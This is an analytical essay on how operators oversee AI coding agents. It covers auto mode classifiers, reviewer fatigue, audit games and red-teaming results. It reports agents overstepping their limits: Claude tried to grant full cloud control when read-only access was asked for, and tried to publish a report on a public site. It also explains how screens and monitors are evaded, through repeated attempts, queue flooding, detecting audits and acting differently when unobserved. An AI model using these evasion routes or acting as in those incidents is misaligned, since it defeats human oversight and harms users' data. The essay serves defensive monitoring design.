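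The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which an earlier auto mode let through 81% of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This account is second-hand. Some of those actions would have skipped the classifier by design, but the miss rate was still 70% among the kinds of action the classifier does check.

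### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because almost all the commands are harmless. With 20 dangerous calls in 100,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.98%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They evidently read the plans, although they may reject one because it is a poor way to do the job rather than because it is dangerous. Plans are also better to ask users about because they come up rarely, are in plain language, and are something users have opinions on.

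According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An operator who adds prompts to be safe may therefore end up with fewer reviewed actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

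I would put little weight on that gap.

The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. Suppose the pipeline flags 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, and the ranking would reverse. Users also choose their mode, and some, like the engineer at Gusto, go back to manual approval for their riskiest work.

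### Why people miss what is rare

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Even experts miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, keeping cancers to about 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were visible to radiologists who were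 looking for them.

The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Suppose suspicion scores for harmless cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for dangerous cases follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who flags anything above 1 misses 16% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. Raising the cutoff to 1.5 cuts false alarms to 7% but nearly doubles the misses, to 31%, even though the reviewer is just as able to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones.

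*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much higher cutoff for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

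When danger is rare, a suspicious-looking case is more likely to be innocent, so raising the cutoff is sensible if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. But the habit is expensive when a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

A higher cutoff may not fully explain the misses. If Evans's radiologists had changed only their cutoff, their false alarm rate should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it fell to 20%. They may also have looked less carefully in the clinic, though with only 50 healthy cases the difference could be chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tracked 60 people's attention during a search and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses in attention.

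The effect was larger in studies that told people after each case whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback is "correct, nothing there". People who approve commands probably learn the same lesson, because the command runs and nothing bad happens.

In most of these experiments, the target appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, far more often than an agent does something dangerous. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A screen that raises the share of dangerous calls in the review queue from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 24 should therefore help the reviewer as well as save money. But each particular danger, such as a command that deletes backups,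 will still be very rare in the queue.

Finding a tumour in a picture differs from judging a command, and the effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* didn't find it, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include more items. A reviewer who is unsure what counts as dangerous might therefore start to object to harmless commands.

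### A trial where triage helped the reviewers

The best evidence that triage can improve human review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard screening or a version with AI triage.

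The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, a group that made up 7.2% of the total. For the riskiest 1.2%, the radiologists were told to call the woman back for tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false. They could see the score from the start. The system also marked suspicious spots on mammograms scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning on the marks.

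*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers that screening missed, which doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The counts of missed cancers here are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI triage | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
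| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers missed | 82 | 93 |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |

With triage, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The difference in missed cancers, 82 versus 93, could easily be chance, but the trial did show that triage was no more than 20% worse, the margin set in advance.

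The miss rate is lower mostly because 76 more cancers were found, and less because 11 fewer were missed. Two groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed. Useful early detection is more likely than unneeded treatment, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive growth did not increase.

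The trial can't separate the effect of the second reader from that of the score or the marks. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score partly to counter the rarity effect, so that they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The radiologists didn't simply follow the score, since they called back only 39% of the women in the riskiest group. They found fewer lobular cancers with AI than without, 31 against 40. That difference may be chance, but a score that is weak on one type of case could produce a similar gap, so it is worth looking for.

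Other trials have found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, where detection rose by 4%, and a Korean study of AI support for single readers, where it rose by 14%. In November 2026, England launched a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

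The biggest difference from agent oversight is that a radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. The AI decided whether each mammogram had one reader or two, whereas triage for agents usually decides whether an action gets one reviewer or none. The result is stronger evidence for giving the riskiest actions a second reviewer than for letting the rest run without review.

The work is different too. Reading mammograms is a radiologist's job, while a permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. Mammograms all have the same format and show most of what the reader needs, but whether a command is dangerous may depend on what the user said an hour ago. Hospitals also learn which readings were wrong from biopsies and two years of follow-up, while few operators have a comparable way to find out which approvals were mistakes.

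### How long cases wait

A reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour can't keep up with 20 arrivals an hour. Cases arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others. Time lost in a quiet spell is gone, while a busy spell leaves a backlog. For one reviewer with random arrivals and randomly varying review times, the standard result is

average time per case = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

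This includes both the wait and the review, which takes three minutes on average.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time per case | Share taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

A small change to the screen's threshold can raise arrivals from 15 to 19, which increases the work by 27% and makes the delay five times as long.

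The cost rule should therefore count the delay a case causes to others as well as its own. At 15 arrivals an hour, one more case adds 48 minutes of total delay across the queue, and at 19 an hour it adds 20 hours. A case worth escalating when the queue is quiet may therefore not be worth escalating when it is busy.

Cases get reviewed sooner when reviewers share a queue. If two reviewers each get 19 cases an hour in separate queues, a case takes an hour on average, including the wait. If both draw from the same queue, the average falls to about 31 minutes. Real delays will often be longer than in this model because flags come in bursts, for example when many agents hit the same obstacle at once.

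In the model, people also work at a constant speed. In practice, reviewers under pressure can clear the queue by reading less, which keeps delays acceptable but raises the miss rate. An operator who tracks only waiting times won't notice the additional misses.

### How many cases one person can take

The earlier cascade sends 417 calls a day to people. If they all arrive within an eight-hour day, that is 52 an hour. Three reviewers who each handle 20 an hour can barely keep up, and a case takes 9 minutes on average, including the wait. A fourth reviewer cuts that to 4 minutes. At $100 an hour each, four reviewers cost $3,200 a day, or $7.67 per review instead of $5, because the operator also pays for the idle time that keeps the queue short.

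Based on waiting time alone, about 15 cases an hour is a reasonable load for someone who could handle 20, but attention may set a lower limit. At 15 an hour, a reviewer reaches 50 cases in 3 hours and 20 minutes, and Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% by their 50th case. The number of cases can't be the only problem, because Evans's six radiologists read 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in about three hours and missed just 12%. Nobody seems to have measured a safe daily load for reviewing agents' actions, so operators will have to test their own reviewers.

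One way to keep reviewers alert is to add known dangerous cases. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays with a known T, followed by feedback, improved detection of the real Ts without increasing false alarms. The benefit depended on how closely the added targets matched the real ones, so planted file deletions probably won't help reviewers spot data leaks.

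One version of the task scattered known targets through it, raising the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. Doing the same with the 417 calls would take about 116 planted commands a day, which would cost $580 to review at $5 each. Catching even one percentage point more of the dangerous calls is worth $1,710 a day, so a gain of that size would cover the cost. Planting commands might not beat adding a second reviewer, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each image.

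Becker and colleagues list several obvious remedies that have failed in the laboratory: making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. A countdown on the "approve" button is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### What to show the reviewer

MASAI suggests telling reviewers how risky the screen rated a case, and letting them form a view before showing them exactly what the screen found. A reviewer who sees the same prompt for a harmless command and a highly suspicious one has to assume that both are probably harmless.

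The reviewer also needs to see what the action would do. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. If the approval prompt shows only the role's name, the reviewer has to know what that role allows. Showing "asked for: read billing data" next to "would grant: full control" makes the mismatch easy to notice.

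Where possible, the operator should ask users to review one plan instead of twenty commands, since users do push back on plans. Reviewing a plan won't cover what the agent improvises later. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which no plan would have mentioned. A departure from an approved plan is a good reason to interrupt someone, and it should happen much less often than a shell command.

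## What happens when an attacker or the model adapts to the screen?

The calculations so far treat a screen's miss rate as fixed. It stays fixed only while dangerous actions resemble those in the test set, and three pressures can make them differ.

An outside attacker can keep changing what an agent reads until a harmful action gets a low score. The attacker only needs to see which attempts succeed, not to understand how the screen works.

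The model itself may act differently where it expects no check. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, injected instructions, and a model having a goal of its own. It wrote in March that it wasn't seeing models with such goals in practice. But a model without such a goal can also act differently where it expects no check. If training has made a model careful only in settings that look like tests, an operator who measures it in those settings will underestimate how often it does something dangerous.

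Training a model against a signal can also make the signal less informative. Suppose a model does something harmful in 100 of 10,000 training runs, and a probe flags 90 of them. The developer penalises every flagged run until the flags stop. The model may have stopped doing the 90 harms that the probe caught and kept the other 10, in which case harm has fallen by 90% but the probe misses everything that remains. Or the model may still do all 100, in ways the probe doesn't detect. The developer sees zero flags either way. Choosing between model versions by how rarely each one sets off the screen can have the same effect more slowly. A developer who wants to keep using a score as an alarm therefore has good reason to leave it out of the training reward.

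### When someone chooses the cases

In the earlier cascade, the screen flags 19 of the 20 dangerous calls each day. If an attacker has chosen all 20 to get past the screen, it flags none of them, and the daily loss rises from $63,200 to $200,000. The total number of flags would fall only slightly, from 8,017 to 7,998. Reviewers would stop finding dangerous calls, which is easy to mistake for a sign that there are fewer of them.

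An attacker can also get past a screen with a low average miss rate by trying repeatedly. If the screen misses 5% of dangerous actions and attempts are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked, and the miss rate for that attack is close to 100%. An agent that retries after a block creates a milder version of this problem, even without harmful intent. Three attempts raise the chance that a dangerous action passes from 5% to 14%, which is a reason to cap retries, as auto mode does.

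A miss rate therefore depends on the test cases as much as on the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that left the target, the risk or the extent of possible damage unclear. This outside test, mentioned earlier, found a miss rate of 81%, compared with 17% and 5.7% in Anthropic's own tests. All three figures could be correct, but they don't predict what a determined attacker would achieve.

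Attackers can also trigger false alarms on purpose. Three reviewers can barely keep up with the 417 calls a day that the cascade already sends them. Another 72 harmless but suspicious-looking calls a day, less than 0.1% of the agent's traffic, would overload them. If calls that nobody reviews run by default, flooding the queue lets dangerous ones through. Blocking unreviewed calls means that flooding only stops work, which usually does less harm. Limiting how many flags one account can add to the shared queue keeps a single attacker from taking up all the reviewers' time.

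Falling back to a weaker check has the same flaw. After repeated blocks, auto mode switches to manual approval by people, who caught far less than the classifier did in Anthropic's experiment. In unattended sessions, auto mode ends the process instead, and the only downside is lost work.

### How many audits deter a violator?

A random audit gives a stronger review to actions chosen at random, regardless of their score, so an attacker or model can't avoid it by lowering a score. Game theorists have studied how often to inspect since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work, according to Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004).

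In the simplest game, a violator gains G if nobody checks and loses D if caught. At an audit rate of r, a violation is worth (1 − r) × G − r × D on average, and honesty is worth nothing. Violations stop paying when

r > G / (G + D)

If G is $1,000 and D is $9,000, auditing just over 10% of actions is enough. If D is only $1,000, the operator has to audit more than half.

Audits that miss some violations have to happen more often. If an audit catches 80% of violations, the audit rate has to exceed 12.5% instead of 10%, and once G is more than four times D, no rate is high enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year, with an 80% chance of spotting a fault in each. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three. The paper recommends improving detection or choosing targets better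 over adding auditors, because automated checks cost almost nothing. But detection in this example can rise only from 80% to 100%, so an operator whose checks are already good has to inspect more.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they impose costs on honest parties too. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, an inspection wrongly accuses an honest party with probability a, at a cost of F. To deter violations, the chance of catching a violator must then exceed (G + a × F) / (G + D). If a is 10% and F is $5,000, the threshold in the first example rises from 10% to 15%.

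Avenhaus also describes a case where the theory fitted badly. On Munich's public transport, the model's best inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine. This is the same formula, since a fare dodger saves the fare and, if caught, pays the fine instead. The city's figures roughly matched that rate, and the fines should have covered the cost of inspections, but they brought in only about half of it. One likely reason is that regular dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could be checked.

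A model that can tell when an audit is coming creates the same problem. The operator can avoid it by sampling completed actions from the logs, so that nothing distinguishes audited actions from others while they are happening. Such an audit comes too late to stop the harm. A check before the action can prevent it, but a delay or an extra request may reveal the check to the model.

The auditor also shouldn't visibly run out of audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other party can count. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in five days, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from a violation. The inspector's best plan is to visit with probability 1/6 on the first day. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/5 on the second day, 1/4 on the third and 1/3 on the fourth, and the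 inspector always visits on the last day. If the inspector announces this plan and keeps to it, the other party obeys the rules until the visit and violates them afterwards. The visit has a two-in-three chance of coming before the last day, which leaves time for a violation.

Committing to an announced plan still helps the inspector. If a caught violation does half as much damage as an uncaught one, the commitment lowers the inspector's expected loss by a quarter. An operator can therefore publish its audit rate, but should hide which actions it selects and whether it has used up the day's audits.

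### Why a model may not respond to penalties

The game assumes a violator who knows the odds and wants to avoid the penalty. An outsider who risks only a free account has a D close to zero, so almost no audit rate would deter them.

A model may have no D. An overeager agent may not recognize that its action is a violation, and an agent following injected instructions is acting for someone else's gain. The threat of retraining or shutdown deters a model only if it affects the model's choices, and an operator has no good way to quantify the deterrent.

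The formula does apply during training, where G and D are rewards. If a shortcut earns +1 when it passes and −9 when an audit catches it, training favours the shortcut as long as audits catch it less than 10% of the time. The model doesn't need to deliberate for this to happen. But if the model can tell which cases will be audited, training can teach it to take the shortcut only in the others.

It is safer to value audits by what they find. Suppose 20 dangerous calls a day get past the screen, and the operator audits 1% of all calls with an 80% chance of recognising a bad one. The chance of finding any particular dangerous call is 0.8%, but the chance of finding at least one of the 600 that get through over 30 days is about 99%. Audits at this rate will very likely expose an attack repeated this often, but they will rarely catch one that has to work only once.

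### Signals that are expensive to fake

An operator can also choose signals that are hard to manipulate. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models manipulation as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other may then spend money or effort changing their own features to get a better verdict. For example, children from homes with more books do better at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could improve their children's chances by filling an attic with unread books.

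In the model, a contestant's payoff is −1 if rejected and +1 if accepted, minus a penalty for changing its features. The contestant therefore changes them whenever the smallest penalty that wins acceptance is less than 2, and the designer can allow for this by moving the cutoff. Suppose a screen lets actions run if their risk score is below 50, and an attacker can lower a score by up to 20 points. Moving the cutoff to 30 blocks any action that would score 50 or more without manipulation. In the original game, contestants with harmless cases between 30 and 50 would also change their features to pass. Most users of an agent wouldn't know to do this, so their harmless actions in that range would become false alarms.

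The better remedy is a signal that an attacker can't change without defeating the purpose of the attack. Rewording a request is easy, but a thief who changes the destination of a bank transfer doesn't get the money, and a spammer who removes a link to malware no longer spreads it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the estimates of how hard it was for them to change their messages were inaccurate. They prove that a designer can get as close as desired to the best possible result when the cost function, which measures how hard each change is, has a simple form, such as a fixed amount per unit of change. For cost functions in general, even a good approximation is computationally intractable.

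Auto mode applies part of this idea by instructing its classifier to judge what a command would do rather than how it reads. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. It also treats chained commands as one action.

In the model in *Strategic Classification*, people respond perfectly to a known rule. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions whether people are that rational. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on who adapts faster. If the operator rarely retrains the screen, attackers have time to settle on their best response to it. If the operator adapts faster than the attackers, the operator ends up responding to them instead. An operator who retrains monthly is still slower than an attacker who can try hundreds of inputs in an afternoon.

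A router that learns when to escalate gives attackers another target. They can try to make it predict that a stronger check wouldn't help, or steer a case to the weakest of several experts. The delegation-value probe described earlier reads the same activations as the probe it corrects, so one change to the input might cause errors in both. A fixed rule that always escalates the most damaging kinds of action would limit the harm, as long as the router can't override it.

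### Dividing checks among sources that return

The same accounts, agents and outside data sources appear repeatedly, so the operator has to decide how often to check each one. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers one culprit in a large population, where each person has a known probability p of being the culprit. The checker picks people at random, checks each with a fixed probability q, and keeps no record of who has already passed. The average number of checks needed to find the culprit is the sum of p / q over everyone, which is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p.

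Suppose one account has a 50% chance of being the culprit and 100 others have 0.5% each. The risky account is 100 times as likely to be the culprit as any other, so it should get 10 times as many checks.

| Rule for choosing whom to check | Share of checks on the risky account | Average checks to find the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 1% | 101 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 101 |
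| In proportion to the square root of risk | 9% | 60.5 |
| Riskiest first, no repeats | First check only | 26 |

Checking accounts in proportion to risk does no better than ignoring risk. It takes two checks on average if the risky account is the culprit, but 200 if it isn't, because half of the checks keep going to an account that has already passed. The last rule is far more efficient, but it works only if an account that passes once stays safe, and an attacker could take over a harmless account the day after its check.

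Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that Press's rule minimises the wrong quantity when there is only one chance to prevent the harm. Meng's example has 880 passengers, one of them a terrorist, and enough staff to check 220. The first row of this table gives Meng's results for the probability that the terrorist escapes, and the other rows extend the calculation to more chances to prevent the harm.

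| Chances to catch the terrorist | Same 220 riskiest each time | Square-root rule | Everyone at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 75% |
| 3 | 15% | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 15% | 3% | 6% |

For an action that could destroy a company's backups, only the first row matters, and the operator should check the highest risks first. For an account that leaks a few records at a time, the square-root rule is better from the third chance onwards, because always checking the same 220 people means the other 660 are never checked.

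Both calculations also assume that the risks stay the same. Meng notes that terrorists might game any rule that treats people differently. Attackers who learn that old accounts get few checks will look for old accounts, so even the safest-looking source needs some random audits.

### Auto mode under attack

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, describes a pilot campaign in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Apollo added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, mentioned earlier, covers both the shared and the unseen attacks.

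The result on unseen attacks is more informative, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks it had. But Apollo had also run the unseen attacks on the old version, so they weren't designed to beat the new one. The retest shows that the improvements carry over to similar attacks, but not how the new version would do against someone who studies it. Anthropic also published no new false alarm rate with these results, so some of the gain may have come from stricter blocking that also stops more harmless actions.

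Apollo Research points out that a monitor can block a risky change when the agent makes it or wait until the change is about to take effect. Waiting avoids some false alarms but leaves fewer chances to stop an attack that gets past one check. Apollo expects to run further campaigns when companies release new monitors or when the risk from new models rises.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a separate test for Anthropic, using 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It ran each scenario 10 times and counted an attack as successful if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

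| Agent | Success without a reviewer | Success with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result is weak evidence about auto mode itself. Without a reviewer, fewer than one attack in 720 would have succeeded, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%, which is better evidence that a reviewer helps. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer was easier to hijack than the Claude models without one.

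The 720 attempts were not independent, because they covered 72 scenarios ten times each. Counting only the scenarios, zero successes would suggest a true success rate below about 4%, compared with about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so all the tested models faced attacks written for another target. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after the test, which could change its result.

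OpenAI reported a 99.3% catch rate for injected instructions in a test that sent every action to the reviewer. Trajectory Labs counted whole attacks, some of which may have succeeded without a request for approval.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger claims an 80% success rate for an attack designed specifically against auto mode, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

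### What each defence is worth

Adding a different kind of signal makes an attack take longer. If two checks each miss 5% of attempts independently and either can block an action, an attacker needs 400 attempts on average, compared with 20 against one check. The second check helps a lot if each attempt costs money or risks a ban, but very little if attempts are free. The attacker needs only one input that passes both checks, so a low average correlation between their errors is only weak evidence that the pair is secure. Signals work better together when an attacker has to defeat each one in a different way. Anthropic notes that a classifier that judges actions can catch a model that conceals its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a model whose actions look harmless.

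Hiding the threshold mostly delays adaptation. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the decisions they see. Any Claude Code user can list auto mode's default rules with one command, so its protection can't depend on keeping them secret. An operator can still withhold exact scores with little harm to users, who mainly need to know which action the system blocked and why.

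Random audits are expensive for the harm they prevent. Having people audit 1% of calls before they run would cost $5,000 a day in the earlier example, about twice as much as the whole cascade. If 20 dangerous calls a day were getting past the screen, these audits would prevent one $10,000 loss about every six days. The main reason to pay for them is to find out if the screen has stopped working.

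Hard limits on access don't depend on recognising danger. An agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them, however harmless the command looks and whoever wrote the instructions. Auto mode's "hard deny" rules are weaker because the classifier still has to recognise that a command would send data outside. Cutting off the network connection would stop the transfer even if the classifier missed it.

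Such limits also stop legitimate work, so they make the most sense for access that an agent rarely needs and that could cause losses so large that the average loss is a poor guide. When the agent needs that access, a person can grant it for one task and withdraw it afterwards. An attacker can still misuse the access that remains, so the operator has to rely on the screen to catch that misuse.

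## How can an operator learn what the screen misses?

A screen's records don't show which dangerous actions it missed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The screen flags 60 of the dangerous actions and 500 harmless ones. Reviewers check all 560 and identify the 60 dangerous ones. The other 40 dangerous actions ran without review, so the miss rate is 40%. But the operator knows only about the 60 that were flagged, and would estimate a miss rate of zero from the records.

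Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%.

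Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It treats the people who had a biopsy as typical of everyone with the same scan result. If 50 of the 75 biopsied people with abnormal scans have cancer, then about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans do. If 5 of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans do. The scan therefore missed an estimated 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%.

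The correction works only if nothing except the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. An operator who investigates unflagged actions only after a complaint breaks this condition, because those actions are more likely to be dangerous than other unflagged actions. Random audits meet the condition, so they can measure how well the screen works, and they may also deter violators.

### How many audits are enough?

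A small audit may find none of the dangerous actions the screen missed. In the example with 10,000 actions, the screen leaves 9,440 unflagged, and 40 of those are dangerous. A 2% random audit of the unflagged actions covers 189 of them and finds 0.8 dangerous ones on average. It has a 45% chance of finding none, which would again put the estimated miss rate at zero. Each dangerous action it finds counts as 50, so finding one puts the estimate at 45% and finding two puts it at 63%.

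Published medical studies have the same problem. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The test's corrected miss rate was zero because the examination found no cases that the test had missed. One such case would have raised that rate to 30%.

An audit that finds nothing dangerous in n random checks of unflagged actions still sets an upper limit on p, the share of those actions that are dangerous. The chance that all n checks come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their first series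 of keyhole operations, but only for series of more than 30.

If 189 audits find no dangerous actions, the limit is 1.6% of the unflagged actions, or about 150 missed dangerous actions. Since the screen caught 60, its miss rate could be as high as 71%. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every dangerous action they review. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 3 / (0.8 × n).

Rarer dangers need far more audits. In the earlier cascade, the screen passes about 92,000 calls a day, including one dangerous call that it misses. Suppose people audit 1,000 of the passed calls every day for a month, at a total cost of $150,000, and find nothing. The upper limit on the share of passed calls that are dangerous is then 1 in 10,000, or about 9 missed calls a day. Since the screen catches 19 dangerous calls a day, the operator can conclude only that it probably misses less than a third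 of them overall.

Planting known dangerous calls takes much less work than random audits. If the screen misses 15 of 300 planted calls, its miss rate on calls of that kind is probably between 3% and 8%. But the result covers only the dangers that someone thought to plant. Random audits would take too much work to confirm a low miss rate here, but they can reveal a large failure that nobody had thought of.

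### Which actions to audit

The screen's scores can make audits more efficient. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed actions are among the 1,000 that scored just below the threshold, and the other 10 are among the remaining 8,440. The operator can audit those 1,000 at a higher rate, as long as it weights each dangerous action it finds by 1 divided by the audit rate. A dangerous action found at a 10% audit rate then counts as 10, and one found at a 1% rate counts as 100.

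| How to spread 189 audits | Missed actions found, on average | Average estimate (true number: 40) | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of all unflagged actions | 0.8 | 40 | 44 |
| 10.5% of near-misses, 1% of the rest | 3.2 | 40 | 35 |
| 7% of near-misses, 1.4% of the rest | 2.2 | 40 | 33 |
| 18.9% of near-misses, none of the rest | 5.7 | 30 | 15 |

The 7% and 1.4% rates are proportional to the square root of each group's share of dangerous actions, as in Press's rule for finding a culprit. Of the plans that are right on average, this one gives the most precise estimate, but the estimate is still poor with only 189 audits. Reducing the typical error to 10 would take about 1,500 audits at the square-root rates, or 2,700 at a uniform rate.

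Auditing only near-misses has the smallest error in the table, but only because the example places just 10 missed actions outside that group. A real operator doesn't know that number and can't learn it by auditing near-misses. An attacker who has studied the screen will also aim for a very low score rather than one just below the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

With enough labelled examples, an operator can choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the screen's miss rate. Suppose the operator has 200 examples of dangerous actions and wants the screen to miss at most 5% of actions like them. Picking the loosest threshold at which the screen misses no more than 10 of the 200 isn't enough, because the result on those examples may be partly due to chance.

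*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each possible threshold as a claim to test. Before looking at the examples, the operator lists the thresholds, starting with the one that flags the most. For each one, the operator calculates the largest chance of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were above 5%. That chance is 6.2% for 5 misses out of 200 and 12.4% for 6, so if the operator accepts a 10% risk of error, a threshold passes with up to 5 misses. The operator works down the list until a threshold fails, then uses the last one that passed.

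The guarantee is that the true miss rate is at most 5%, with a probability of at least 90%. The probability reflects chance in which 200 examples the operator collected. An operator with an unlucky set will choose a threshold with a miss rate above 5%, and can't tell this from the data.

If the operator tests 100 thresholds without fixing the order in advance and picks any that pass, each test needs a stricter standard, because at least one bad threshold is more likely to pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 10% risk by 100, so a threshold passes only if it misses at most 1 of the 200 examples.

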